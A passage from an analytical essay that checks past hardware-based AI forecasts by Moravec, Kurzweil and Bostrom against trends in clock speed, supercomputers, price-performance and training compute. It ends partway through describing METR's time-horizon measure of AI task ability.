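A large error still amounts to only a few doublings, but the time those doublings take now grows exponentially with their number. For a distant threshold, a hundredfold error roughly doubles the wait.

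### Processor clock speeds

Clock speed is the clearest case of a computing trend that stopped. It doubled nearly every 18 months in personal computer processors from the late 1980s to 2002, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). In April 2002, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted that it would reach 30 gigahertz (30 billion cycles per second) by 2010.

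The forecast still looked reachable two years later. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) put Intel's fastest processor at 3.6 gigahertz in October 2004. Reaching 30 gigahertz would take three more doublings, which at the old rate would have happened by the middle of 2009. But according to the article, Intel had reportedly abandoned a 4-gigahertz Pentium it had planned to sell by the end of the year. Intel did release a 3.8-gigahertz processor that November. Ten years later, as Semiconductor Engineering notes, no standard commercial processor ran at twice that speed, and today's speeds of about 5 gigahertz are less than half a doubling above it.

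The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains the physics. Under Dennard scaling, engineers made each generation of transistors about 1.4 times smaller in every dimension and cut the voltage by the same factor. Three things followed:

1. Twice as many transistors fitted on the same area.
2. Each transistor could switch 1.4 times as fast.
3. Each switch used about 2.8 times less energy.

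A chip's power consumption is the number of transistors multiplied by the switches each makes per second and the energy per switch. With each generation, the number of transistors doubled, clock speed rose 1.4-fold and the energy per switch fell 2.8-fold, so power changed by a factor of 2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.8, or 1, and the new chip ran no hotter than the old one. But the energy per switch depends on the square of the voltage. Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage, that energy fell only 1.4-fold per generation, so power and heat would have doubled each time (2 × 1.4 ÷ 1.4 = 2). Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip, so designers kept adding transistors but stopped raising clock speeds.

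This was visible in advance on a chart of power, though it would not have been on a chart of clock speeds. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, plotted the heat produced per square centimetre of processor and marked the levels for a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun on the same scale. The National Research Council adds that power had been rising even while Dennard scaling worked. Designers had been using faster transistors and also dividing each instruction into shorter steps, which raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed. Someone who had split the trend into its causes, as Moore did in 1975, could have seen the trouble before Gelsinger made his forecast.

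Forecasters also underestimated the slowdown once it had begun. The semiconductor industry's 2005 roadmap still projected that clock speeds would rise 17 percent a year through 2022. The 2007 edition cut this to about 8 percent, starting from 4.7 gigahertz. Even at that rate, clock speeds would have reached 15 gigahertz in 2022, about three times what processors reached.

### Supercomputers and the exaflop

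Supercomputers kept getting faster after clock speeds stalled, because their builders could add processors. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the 500 fastest machines twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of equations. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first machine to reach a petaflop (10¹⁵ FLOP/s), and people began to ask when one would reach an exaflop, a thousand times more.

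Jack Dongarra, one of the list's editors, answered by extrapolation. The first gigaflop machine had appeared 22 years earlier and the first teraflop machine 11 years earlier, so speed had grown a thousandfold every 11 years. Softpedia quoted his conclusion that "in 11 years we will have an exaflop", which meant 2019 and a doubling about every 13 months. The following year, Feldman (2009), in *IBM Stays Atop TOP500 By Sitting Tight*, extrapolated the list's trend to get a date of 2020 but added that many specialists doubted it.

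Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed an exaflop in 2022. Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, put this seven years later than the target date that the US defence research agency DARPA set in 2008, and four years later than the date they get by extending the earlier trend.

The list's editors had already measured the slowdown. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) fitted separate trends to the years before and after 2008. They also looked at newly installed machines without special-purpose chips, and separated the speed of each processor from the number of processors:

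| | Before 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in speed of the 500th-ranked machine | 1.91-fold | 1.55-fold |
| Yearly growth in speed per processor | 1.45-fold | 1.45-fold |
| Yearly growth in processors per machine | 1.29-fold | 1.07-fold |
| Time for the 500th-ranked machine to become 1,000 times faster | 10.7 years | 15.8 years |

Individual processors improved as fast as before, but buyers were increasing their processor orders more slowly, which caused most of the slowdown. By 2019, Strohmaier attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling (The Next Platform, 2019). The two explanations are compatible, since a machine with more processors needs more electricity unless each processor needs less. As a result, according to *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017), a computing centre that already uses all its available power must put up a new building or wait for more efficient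 chips, and the average machine was staying on the list three times as long as in 2008.

Growth in the average speed of all 500 machines also slowed a few years later. The average had risen a thousandfold between 2002 and 2013, but then its growth dropped abruptly to about 40 percent a year, according to Data Center Knowledge. At that rate, speed doubles about every two years, and a hundredfold error in a threshold shifts the date it is reached by almost 14 years. At Dongarra's rate, the shift would have been a little over seven years.

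The exaflop date also depended partly on money. Kogge and Dally calculate that Summit, the leading machine of 2018, would have reached an exaflop if it had been 6.7 times larger. At that size it would have drawn about 67 megawatts, over three times the 20-megawatt limit in the original goal. The technology therefore arrived in the year the trend predicted, but nobody was willing to pay for enough of it. InsideHPC's *The Exascale Timeframe* (2012) had already called 2018 "a stretch goal" and given 2020 to 2022 as the realistic range for a machine whose price and power consumption mattered.

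Horst Simon, another of the list's editors, bet $2,000 that no machine would reach an exaflop by November 2019. In TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*, he said straight-line extrapolation was wrong because supercomputing faced a change of technology. Simon won the bet, but part of his reasoning was wrong. He thought recent gains in energy efficiency came from a single switch to new kinds of processor, with "no more magic" to come. By his figures, the most efficient machines of 2013 used one to two megawatts per petaflop. Frontier needed about 19 kilowatts per petaflop, an improvement of 50 to 100 times in nine years.

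Bostrom's forecast did well over the same period. Summit became the first machine to pass his upper threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018, between his forecast dates of 2015 and 2024. From his starting point to Summit, performance doubled about every 15 months on average. He had trusted the trend only until 2012, and Kogge and Dally date the slowdown among the fastest machines to 2013.

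Growth at the top has since slowed much further. China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 at 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, 2026), roughly twice Frontier's speed in 2022. At Dongarra's rate, speed would have increased twelvefold in those four years. In November 2026 the top ten did not change. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that only 27 new machines entered the list, the fewest in its history, and that the combined speed of all 500 had risen by 4.4 percent in six months. At that pace it would double every eight years.

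The Top500 trend slowed partly because the list no longer covers where computing is growing, so the slowdown does not show that computing in general has slowed to that pace. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) explains that AI companies are buying the chips and memory that supercomputers would have used. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, and most of those chips go into data centres that never appear on the list.

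### What a dollar buys

Around 2000, Moravec and Kurzweil both thought the computing speed a dollar buys was doubling every year. Moravec saw hints in his chart that the doubling time would shrink further. The doubling time has been longer for graphics processors, which now run most AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives a doubling time of 2.46 years, or 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Epoch AI's latest estimate, for AI chips bought since 2023, is 1.7 years.

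| Trend in price-performance | Doubling time | Cost of a hundredfold threshold error |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec and Kurzweil, around 2000 | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| Graphics processors, earlier estimate | 2.46 years | 16 years |
| Graphics processors for machine learning, earlier estimate | 2.07 years | 14 years |
| AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3) | 11 years (9 to 15) |
| AI chips, 2023 to mid-2024 only | 12 years | 79 years |
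| AI chips, mid-2024 to 2025 only | about 1 year | about 7 years |

The last two rows split Epoch AI's latest series at the middle of 2024. Growth before then was only 6 percent a year. A forecaster could have mistaken this pause between two generations of chips for the end of the trend, then mistaken the catch-up growth in 2025 for a return to Kurzweil's rate.

Epoch AI's earlier estimates and its later one measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't prove that progress has sped up. The earlier ones count FLOP/s per dollar for each model of chip. The later one weights chips by how much buyers spent on them and adjusts for the number of bits in each operation. A longer comparison supports the later figure, though. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is a doubling about every 1.7 years.

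These data also provide a rough test of the two $1,000 forecasts. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second. Moravec had expected 10¹⁴ instructions per second for that price in the 2020s, so his date was right if an eight-bit operation counts as an instruction. Kurzweil had expected 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023, over a hundred times more than buyers actually got two years after that. Allowing for inflation since 2001 reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 60, which is six doublings, or ten years at 1.7 years each. (Nvidia's profit margins account for some of the gap. Google's newer chips deliver about 2.6 times as much per dollar as the average, but Google gets them at close to the cost of making them.)

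Kurzweil set a higher threshold and relied on growth that would keep accelerating. Moravec's forecast had more room for error because his threshold was low enough for computers to reach in the 2020s even though the doubling time lengthened.

Costs can also rise for a while. ITPro reports that AI companies bought so much memory in 2026 that other buyers struggled to get it, and a shortage like that pushes prices up.

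Suppose a shortage raised the price of a fixed amount of computing by 30 percent in a year when, on Epoch AI's trend, it would have fallen by a third. The price would end the year at nearly twice the trend level, and the crossing date would come about 1.6 years later. The delay would disappear only if new factories brought the price back to the old trend. Hard-drive prices did not return to their old trend after the floods of 2011.

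### Growth that depends on growing inputs

Buyers can increase the number of processors in a supercomputer by spending more. When growth in a measure of progress depends on growing inputs like this one, the trend can look steady for decades and still slow down as soon as spending stops rising.

Moore's law depended on a growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the growth in transistors per chip with the number of researchers working on it. The growth rate was roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, but the effective number of researchers increased 18-fold, so each researcher contributed far less to the growth in 2014 than in 1971.

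This can be turned into a doubling time. With one doubling every two years, those 43 years contain about 21 doublings. If the work gets harder with each doubling, an 18-fold increase over the whole period means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research effort than the last. Had the industry kept the number of researchers constant, each doubling would have taken 14 percent longer than the one before. Ten doublings would then have taken almost 40 years instead of 20. So the case of lengthening doublings is a realistic one: it's roughly what would have happened to Moore's law on a flat research budget. (Wright's law gives a similar warning about flat production.)

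Computing used to train AI has grown even faster. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the training compute of the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or nearly elevenfold each year. Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that the amount of computing a dollar bought was growing many times more slowly, so most of the growth had to come from larger budgets. If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, spending has to grow about eightfold a year to sustain the trend. At that rate, a $10 million training run would be followed three years later by one costing over $5 billion.

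As the critics predicted, this pace didn't last. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, had used about 10²³ operations by October 2017. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the largest training run of mid-2020 would have used about 500 times as much. GPT-3, released then, used roughly as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Training compute for leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies kept raising their budgets, so growth did not slow to the rate at which chips were getting cheaper.

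| Assumption about training compute | Growth over six years |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend continues, doubling every 3.5 months | 1.5 million-fold |
| Epoch AI's measured trend, doubling every 5.2 months | 15,000-fold |
| Budgets stay flat and price-performance doubles every 1.7 years | 12-fold |

Extrapolating OpenAI's trend would have overestimated six years of growth by a factor of about a hundred. Assuming that budgets would stop growing would have underestimated it by a factor of more than a thousand. The critics had correctly identified where the growth came from, but predicting how much companies will spend requires forecasting what they expect to earn from that spending.

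The same problem applies to the present trend. Training costs have been growing about 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a $1 billion training run becomes a $500 billion one in five years. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, unless developers trained for longer. Underestimating a threshold a hundredfold delays the date it is reached by less than three years if training compute doubles every 5.2 months, but by more than eleven if it doubles every 1.7 years. The additional doublings come last, so they are the most likely to fall after growth slows.

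### Warnings that came too early

People who expected growth to stop have often been wrong too. Moravec describes two waves of such warnings about chips. In the mid-1970s, when a chip held about ten thousand components and its finest details were nearing three micrometres, experienced engineers wrote that growth would soon end. They pointed out that the details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and that radiation was erasing the smaller memory cells. They also expected random variation to make most components useless soon, because each contained so few impurity atoms.

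Chip makers solved all of these problems with shorter wavelengths, lower voltages, better insulation and non-radioactive packaging. According to Moravec, many of the solutions had been in research laboratories for years, but the engineers who wrote the warnings were busy perfecting existing processes and had hardly noticed them. Once companies needed the solutions, they spent large sums developing them.

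Critics also repeatedly predicted the end of optical lithography, the use of light to print circuits. Semiconductor Engineering traces such predictions back to 1977, with another in 1986, yet chip makers were still using the method in 2014. The same article describes a chart from about 2004 in which the share of working chips fell with each new generation. Extending that line gave a forecast that proved too pessimistic, because manufacturers began adding layers more slowly and reduced the defects in each one.

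In a second wave of warnings in 1996, scientific magazines and national newspapers said that progress in electronics might end within a decade. They cited billion-dollar factories, transistors so small that electrons would leak through them, and rising heat. Moravec, writing soon afterwards, expected the industry to overcome these problems as it had overcome the earlier ones.

The 1996 warnings were wrong about transistors, which kept shrinking for decades, but much closer on clock speeds. Leakage and heat, two of the reasons given, stopped clock speeds from rising about nine years later, very close to the predicted date. Moravec's argument that where there is enough financial incentive, "there is a way" fits the 1970s but not this case. Intel had an enormous incentive to sell a 30-gigahertz processor but found no practical way to cool one.

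Kurzweil had a more general reply to such warnings. He predicted in his 2001 essay that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, but that computing would keep growing. In his account, integrated circuits were the fifth technology to sustain the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Whenever one approached its limits, another took over. He therefore saw the long-term trend as a chain of S-curves that could continue past the limits of any single technology.

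This is a good answer to someone who fits one logistic curve to one technology and treats its ceiling as final. It has also had some success since 2001. Price-performance kept improving after clock speeds stalled, as processors working in parallel took over much of the growth and graphics chips designed for video games turned out to suit neural networks.

Growth did not continue at the pace Kurzweil expected. He had calculated that the doubling time fell from three years in the first half of the twentieth century to two years in the 1950s and 1960s and one year by 2001, and he thought that each new technology would speed up growth further. Epoch AI estimates that the doubling time has since been closer to two years. Kurzweil's history contains only four changes of technology, too few to establish how quickly a successor appears or how fast it will improve. In 1998, Moravec's candidates for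 a successor included quantum dots and transistors that switch single electrons, which he thought might pack in a thousand times as many components, but manufacturers still build processors from ordinary silicon transistors.

A five-year gap between one technology's last improvement and its successor's arrival delays every later threshold by five years, even if growth then resumes at the old rate. If the successor also improves half as fast, each remaining doubling takes twice as long, including the 6.64 doublings that a hundredfold error adds.

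## Whether enough hardware brings the expected ability

A forecast that computers will match people by a certain year combines two claims. The first is that hardware of a certain speed will exist by then at a certain price. The second is that an ability, such as doing a person's job, will follow. Slower growth can delay the hardware, but even if the hardware arrives exactly as forecast, the ability may not follow.

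The forecasters knew this and often gave separate dates for hardware and software. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, reproduced in the forum post *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, Kurzweil expected brain-level hardware for $1,000 by 2020 and the software around 2030. Bostrom thought the hardware might exist as early as 2004, and made "a wild guess" that the neuroscience behind the software would take fifteen years, until 2012. He added in 2008 that he had only set out the case for early superintelligence, and that he thought the chance of superintelligence by 2033 was below 50 percent.

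### Checking the hardware

In 1988 Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, $10 million would buy 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. Bostrom records that the US Department of Energy ordered an $85 million IBM supercomputer of that speed for 2000. Cutting the price to $10 million takes 3.1 doublings of price-performance, or three to five years at the rates of the time, so $10 million could buy that speed by about 2005.

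Moravec later forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, lists Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, at $1,600 and 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. US prices rose by almost 90 percent between 1998 and 2023, so $1,000 in 1998 money bought almost exactly the speed he had forecast. The post labels this speed as 8-bit, but it is the card's speed for 32-bit numbers, and its 8-bit speed is several times higher. A graphics card is not a whole computer, and it rarely reaches its peak speed on real work, but Moravec's forecast ran until 2030.

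His memory forecast failed. He wanted 10¹⁴ bytes to go with the speed, but the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of that. He and Bostrom had relied on having one byte of memory for each operation per second, while this card has one byte for every 3,400 operations per second.

Kurzweil's forecast was much too early. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. At the end of 2025, $1,000 in 2005 money bought about 3 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second. That is five doublings short, or between eight and nine years at Epoch AI's rate of one doubling every 1.7 years. Counting 16-bit operations instead would typically halve the speed and add another 1.7 years.

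| Forecast | Speed and price | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $10 million | before 2010 | about 2003 to 2005 |
| Bostrom, lower threshold | 10¹⁴, best supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | by 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | about 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | about 2020 | mid-2030s, if the trend holds |

Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* also lists Kurzweil's prediction that computers would be able to simulate an entire human brain in 2025. The largest simulations so far use simplified neurons.

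### What followed in 2005 and 2015

When Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he still knew of no major breakthrough. This was a weak test, because AI researchers did not have Blue Gene/L, and he had allowed up to ten years for them to get a machine like it.

Ten years later, Grace (2015) calculated what such hardware cost to use. A conversion formula fitted to real computers puts Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. An hour of computing at one FLOP/s cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars, so an hour at that speed cost about $3. Grace did the same for higher estimates and calculated when hardware matching each would cost no more than a worker paid $100 an hour, assuming prices fall tenfold every four years.

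| Estimate for the brain | Cost per hour in 2015 | Falls to $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | $3 | about 2009 |
| Kurzweil, 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | about 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons, 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | about 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour of cells, 10²² | $1 billion | about 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry, 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | about 2055 |

(If price-performance doubles only every 1.7 years, a tenfold fall takes 5.6 years, and the last date becomes 2071.)

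These dates come earlier than Moravec's because Grace set a higher price limit. A machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years is worth about $1 million, so she saw no reason for employers to wait until it cost $1,000, which is 16 cents an hour over three years of 40-hour weeks.

Grace wrote that if Moravec's estimate, her conversion and her prices were all correct, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution." There was no such revolution in 2015, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong. The error was probably not in the conversion or the prices, because the cost could have been thirty times higher and still matched a $100-an-hour worker. Either Moravec's figure for the brain was too low or software mattered a great deal, and we can't tell which from the calculation. Grace concluded that anyone sure that human-level hardware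 had already arrived uneventfully could rule out the view that progress depends almost entirely on hardware, but nobody could be sure of this when estimates ranged from $3 to $1 trillion an hour.

### What the threshold left out

Even with fast enough hardware, researchers still have to work out what program to run. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts, the AI pioneer John McCarthy said in 1977 that his field first needed conceptual breakthroughs from "1.7 Einsteins", and then about a third of a Manhattan Project.

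Bostrom thought a brain-like program would need learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. He had evidence that the structure could be fairly simple. When researchers sent visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, the region learned to respond to visual features. People blind from an early age can also use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one part of the cortex can learn to do what another part normally does, each skill did not need to evolve separately. But whales and dolphins have bigger cortices than people and no abstract language, and Bostrom accepted that a large cortex "is not sufficient for human intelligence."

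Bostrom guessed 2012 for the software, and that was the year of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current period of progress in AI. AlexNet's developers trained it by backpropagation, which adjusts each connection in a network to reduce its errors. But Bostrom had called backpropagation biologically unrealistic and thought it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Today's language models learn by the same method and have billions of connections.

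AI researchers also did not have the computers that forecasters charted. By Moravec's account, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the ones that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. In the 1960s a machine of roughly that speed cost a few million dollars. As research budgets shrank and the number of groups grew, researchers moved to $100,000 minicomputers, then $10,000 workstations, then $1,000 personal computers, all about equally fast. Nearly seventeen doublings had gone into cheaper machines for more users. The speed available to a typical AI program rose only after 1990, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

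Chess was an exception because computer companies lent programmers their best machines for the publicity. Moravec wrote that chess programs went from terrible play to world champion through "a handful of good ideas", libraries of openings and endings, careful tuning, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined. This is decent evidence that lack of hardware had held AI back, although chess suits fast searching better than most problems.

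Since 2012 AI researchers have had the opposite experience, because growing budgets have given them far more computing than price-performance alone would have.

### Running a system and training it

A threshold in operations per second is the speed a machine needs to run a finished program. If the program has to learn, producing it takes far more computing than running it. Moravec expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning, after which the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot.

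To produce one word fragment, the language model GPT-3 needs about two operations for each of its 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. A computer with the speed Moravec required could in principle produce nearly 300 fragments a second, much faster than anyone talks. But training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which the same computer would need about a hundred years to perform.

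Epoch AI estimates that training compute has since doubled about every five months. On that trend, a leading model of mid-2026 takes roughly 5 × 10²⁷ operations to train. Moravec's $1,000 computer would need about 1.6 million years to perform them. To finish in a hundred days, a developer needs the combined speed of more than five million such computers, over five thousand times what Moravec allowed for the factory.

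The brain comparison also fails when it includes the computing used for learning. A brain running at 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years. Training GPT-3 took about three times as many, yet GPT-3 was far less capable than a thirty-year-old. A forecaster can reply that the brain's true speed is higher, or that people learn more efficiently, but each reply adds an unknown missing from the original threshold.

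One such unknown is the training data. Bostrom thought that cameras and microphones would easily provide it, but GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion word fragments, hundreds of times more language than a person hears or reads in a lifetime. Developers could collect that much only because people had spent decades putting text online for other reasons, which no one could have predicted from a chart of processor speeds.

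### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that software would arrive far too late for Kurzweil's Singularity in 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes three ways they considered for programmers to get human-level software: understanding the brain, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought understanding the brain would take too long because the more scientists learn about it, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, a problem they called the complexity brake. They argued that copying a brain requires much of the same understanding, because a scan doesn't show how each part behaves. They thought AI research was a long way from building an equivalent from scratch and would meet the same brake.

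If they are right, each step in understanding takes longer than the last, while each doubling of computing power takes the same time. The hardware would then be ready before the software.

Kurzweil had already answered much of this in *The Singularity Is Near*. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" but argued that knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially. By his account, the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data were doubling every year, and researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. He therefore expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges take it for a person.

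He also thought the brain's design had to be fairly simple. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he estimated that the human genome, without its repetitions, contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. Describing all the brain's connections would take a million times as much, so most of them must come from growth and learning instead of a detailed plan.

This limits how long the design is, but not how long it takes to find, just as a safe's combination can be hard to find even though it is only a few digits long. AI Impacts notes a similar gap in the scanning argument, since Kurzweil never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress. It finds the same fault in Allen's opposing case. Allen argued that progress was slow and the distance great, but he measured neither, and without those measurements nobody can tell whether 2045 is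 too early.

Neuroscience has advanced at about the pace Allen and Greaves expected, and researchers still have no complete simulation of a worm with 302 neurons. This slow progress mattered less than either side thought it would, because engineers took the third route, building systems that learn, with little help from brain scans. Allen and Greaves had expected that route to be slow, while Kurzweil had expected progress to come mainly from studying the brain.

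### Yudkowsky's objection to brain comparisons

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue between himself and imaginary versions of earlier forecasters, Yudkowsky objects that no amount of neuroscience can determine the threshold. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building intelligence, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but the second is hard to measure, and almost nobody knows anything about the third.

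On a logarithmic chart, the computing available is a rising line, and the computing required for human-level AI is a line that falls as researchers learn more. Human-level AI becomes possible where the lines cross. Suppose available computing doubles every 18 months and the requirement halves every 18 months. The gap then shrinks fourfold every 18 months, so a millionfold gap closes in 15 years and a billionfold gap in about 22. Even a forecaster who knows both rates exactly can't predict when the lines will cross without knowing how much computing is required now. In Yudkowsky's view, the brain can't supply that figure, because it only shows how much computing evolution needed with very different methods.

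Yudkowsky expects the requirement to fall below the brain's level eventually. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can take few steps in sequence and has to work on many things at once. A chip can take billions of steps a second in sequence. It can imitate a thousand simultaneous steps by doing them one after another, but a slow parallel machine cannot speed up a task in which each step depends on the one before. He therefore considers counting operations as misleading as counting watts. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

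Computing is a more plausible source of AI progress than electricity, though, because AI has improved as computing power has grown. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman pointed out that the computing used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and human research effort by only a few. He thought hardware had contributed more to progress than research had.

Chess experiments by a researcher named Hippke, which another commenter described, roughly compare the gains from software and hardware. With a modern program, the winner of the 1995 world computer championship could have won with about 50 times less computing, a gain of under six doublings. With modern hardware, the same win would have cost far less than a thousandth as much, a gain of more than ten doublings. But no realistic amount of hardware could raise the 1995 program to the standard of 2015, because old programs gain less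 and less from additional computing. New methods were necessary for additional hardware to keep improving play.

Yudkowsky's comparison with watts is too harsh on forecasts that use computing, but his point about the threshold holds, because hardware can drive most of the progress while the amount needed for a particular ability remains unknown. The brain does show that a certain amount of hardware is enough for someone with the right software, which puts an upper limit on the hardware needed but not on when the ability will arrive.

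### Whether Moravec has been misread

Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010. Several commenters called this unfair, because *Mind Children* gives 2010 only as the date for a supercomputer. One of them found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" elsewhere in it, which implies 2028. Another quoted Moravec's description of robots half a century ahead that would reason far better than people and roughly match them in perception and movement. A further defence was that Moravec saw cheap hardware as a precondition for serious research, which would then take time to produce results.

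Old AI forecasts are often remembered as bolder than they were. Muehlhauser traced several famous ones to their sources. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but he also expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that call for flexibility in rough surroundings. Life magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky had promised a machine of average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying so. Other forecasts were as bold as their reputation. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took forty.

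The commenters are right about 2010. Treating hardware as a precondition is riskier, because no outcome can count against a forecast that allows any delay before the ability appears. Supercomputers became about 8,000 times faster between Blue Gene/L in 2005 and the leading machine of June 2026, so a forecaster who accepts a delay that long might as well have set the threshold 8,000 times higher.

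### What AI can do in 2026

As of late 2026, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is good evidence for the forecasters' main idea that machines would gain broad intellectual abilities as computing became cheaper. Moravec reports that many of their contemporaries expected this to take centuries, so he and Kurzweil were much closer.

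Moravec was also right about how it would happen. He noticed that as computers grew faster, programs that learned from examples overtook those people had coded by hand, first in reading print and then in handwriting and speech. He compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers have indeed reached human level in mathematics, while robots still lag behind people at most manual work. Conversation is harder to place in this order, because language models became fluent before they were good at mathematics.

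The match in dates supports the method less than it seems to. The computer Moravec forecast was available for $1,000 in about 2023, just as AI was becoming widely useful, but developers trained the new systems on clusters up to several million times faster. They could afford those clusters only because their budgets had grown so much. If budgets had stayed at 1990s levels, Moravec's hardware forecast would still have come true in the same year, but AI would not have had these abilities.

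The results of 2026 also do not confirm any particular estimate of the brain's computing power. AI systems can prove theorems but can't reliably tidy a kitchen, so they have not reached the human level that the thresholds were meant to mark. The humanlike robots that the forecasters predicted do not exist yet, and brain scanning, the route Kurzweil proposed, contributed little.

The hardware is also arriving later than Kurzweil predicted. If a machine passes his Turing test by 2029, it will do so several years before $1,000 buys the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he thought it needed, and anyone relying on that price as a warning will get it too late.

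In a more extreme case from Moravec's article, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions. Moravec estimates that a human brain does that much computing in a second and a half. EQP could do little else, but a forecaster who assumed that a computer would need brain-level hardware to solve an open problem in mathematics would have predicted such a proof many years too late.

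## The same method applied to the tasks AI can do

Since 2025, many forecasters have made this calculation without comparing computers to the brain. They measure how long a task AI systems can complete, find how quickly that length has grown, and calculate when the systems will be able to complete some much longer task. They use the same waiting-time formula, but extrapolate an ability instead of computer speed.

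The best-known measurement comes from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) ranked tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and growth might have sped up in 2024. Kwa and colleagues wrote that if the trend continued, within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

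### How METR measures a time horizon

No single test was easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025, so METR combined three. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest has 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, sets research problems in machine learning on which an expert can make progress in eight hours. A third set, HCAST, covers programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

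1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has a simple form if the chance of success is written as odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

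odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^β

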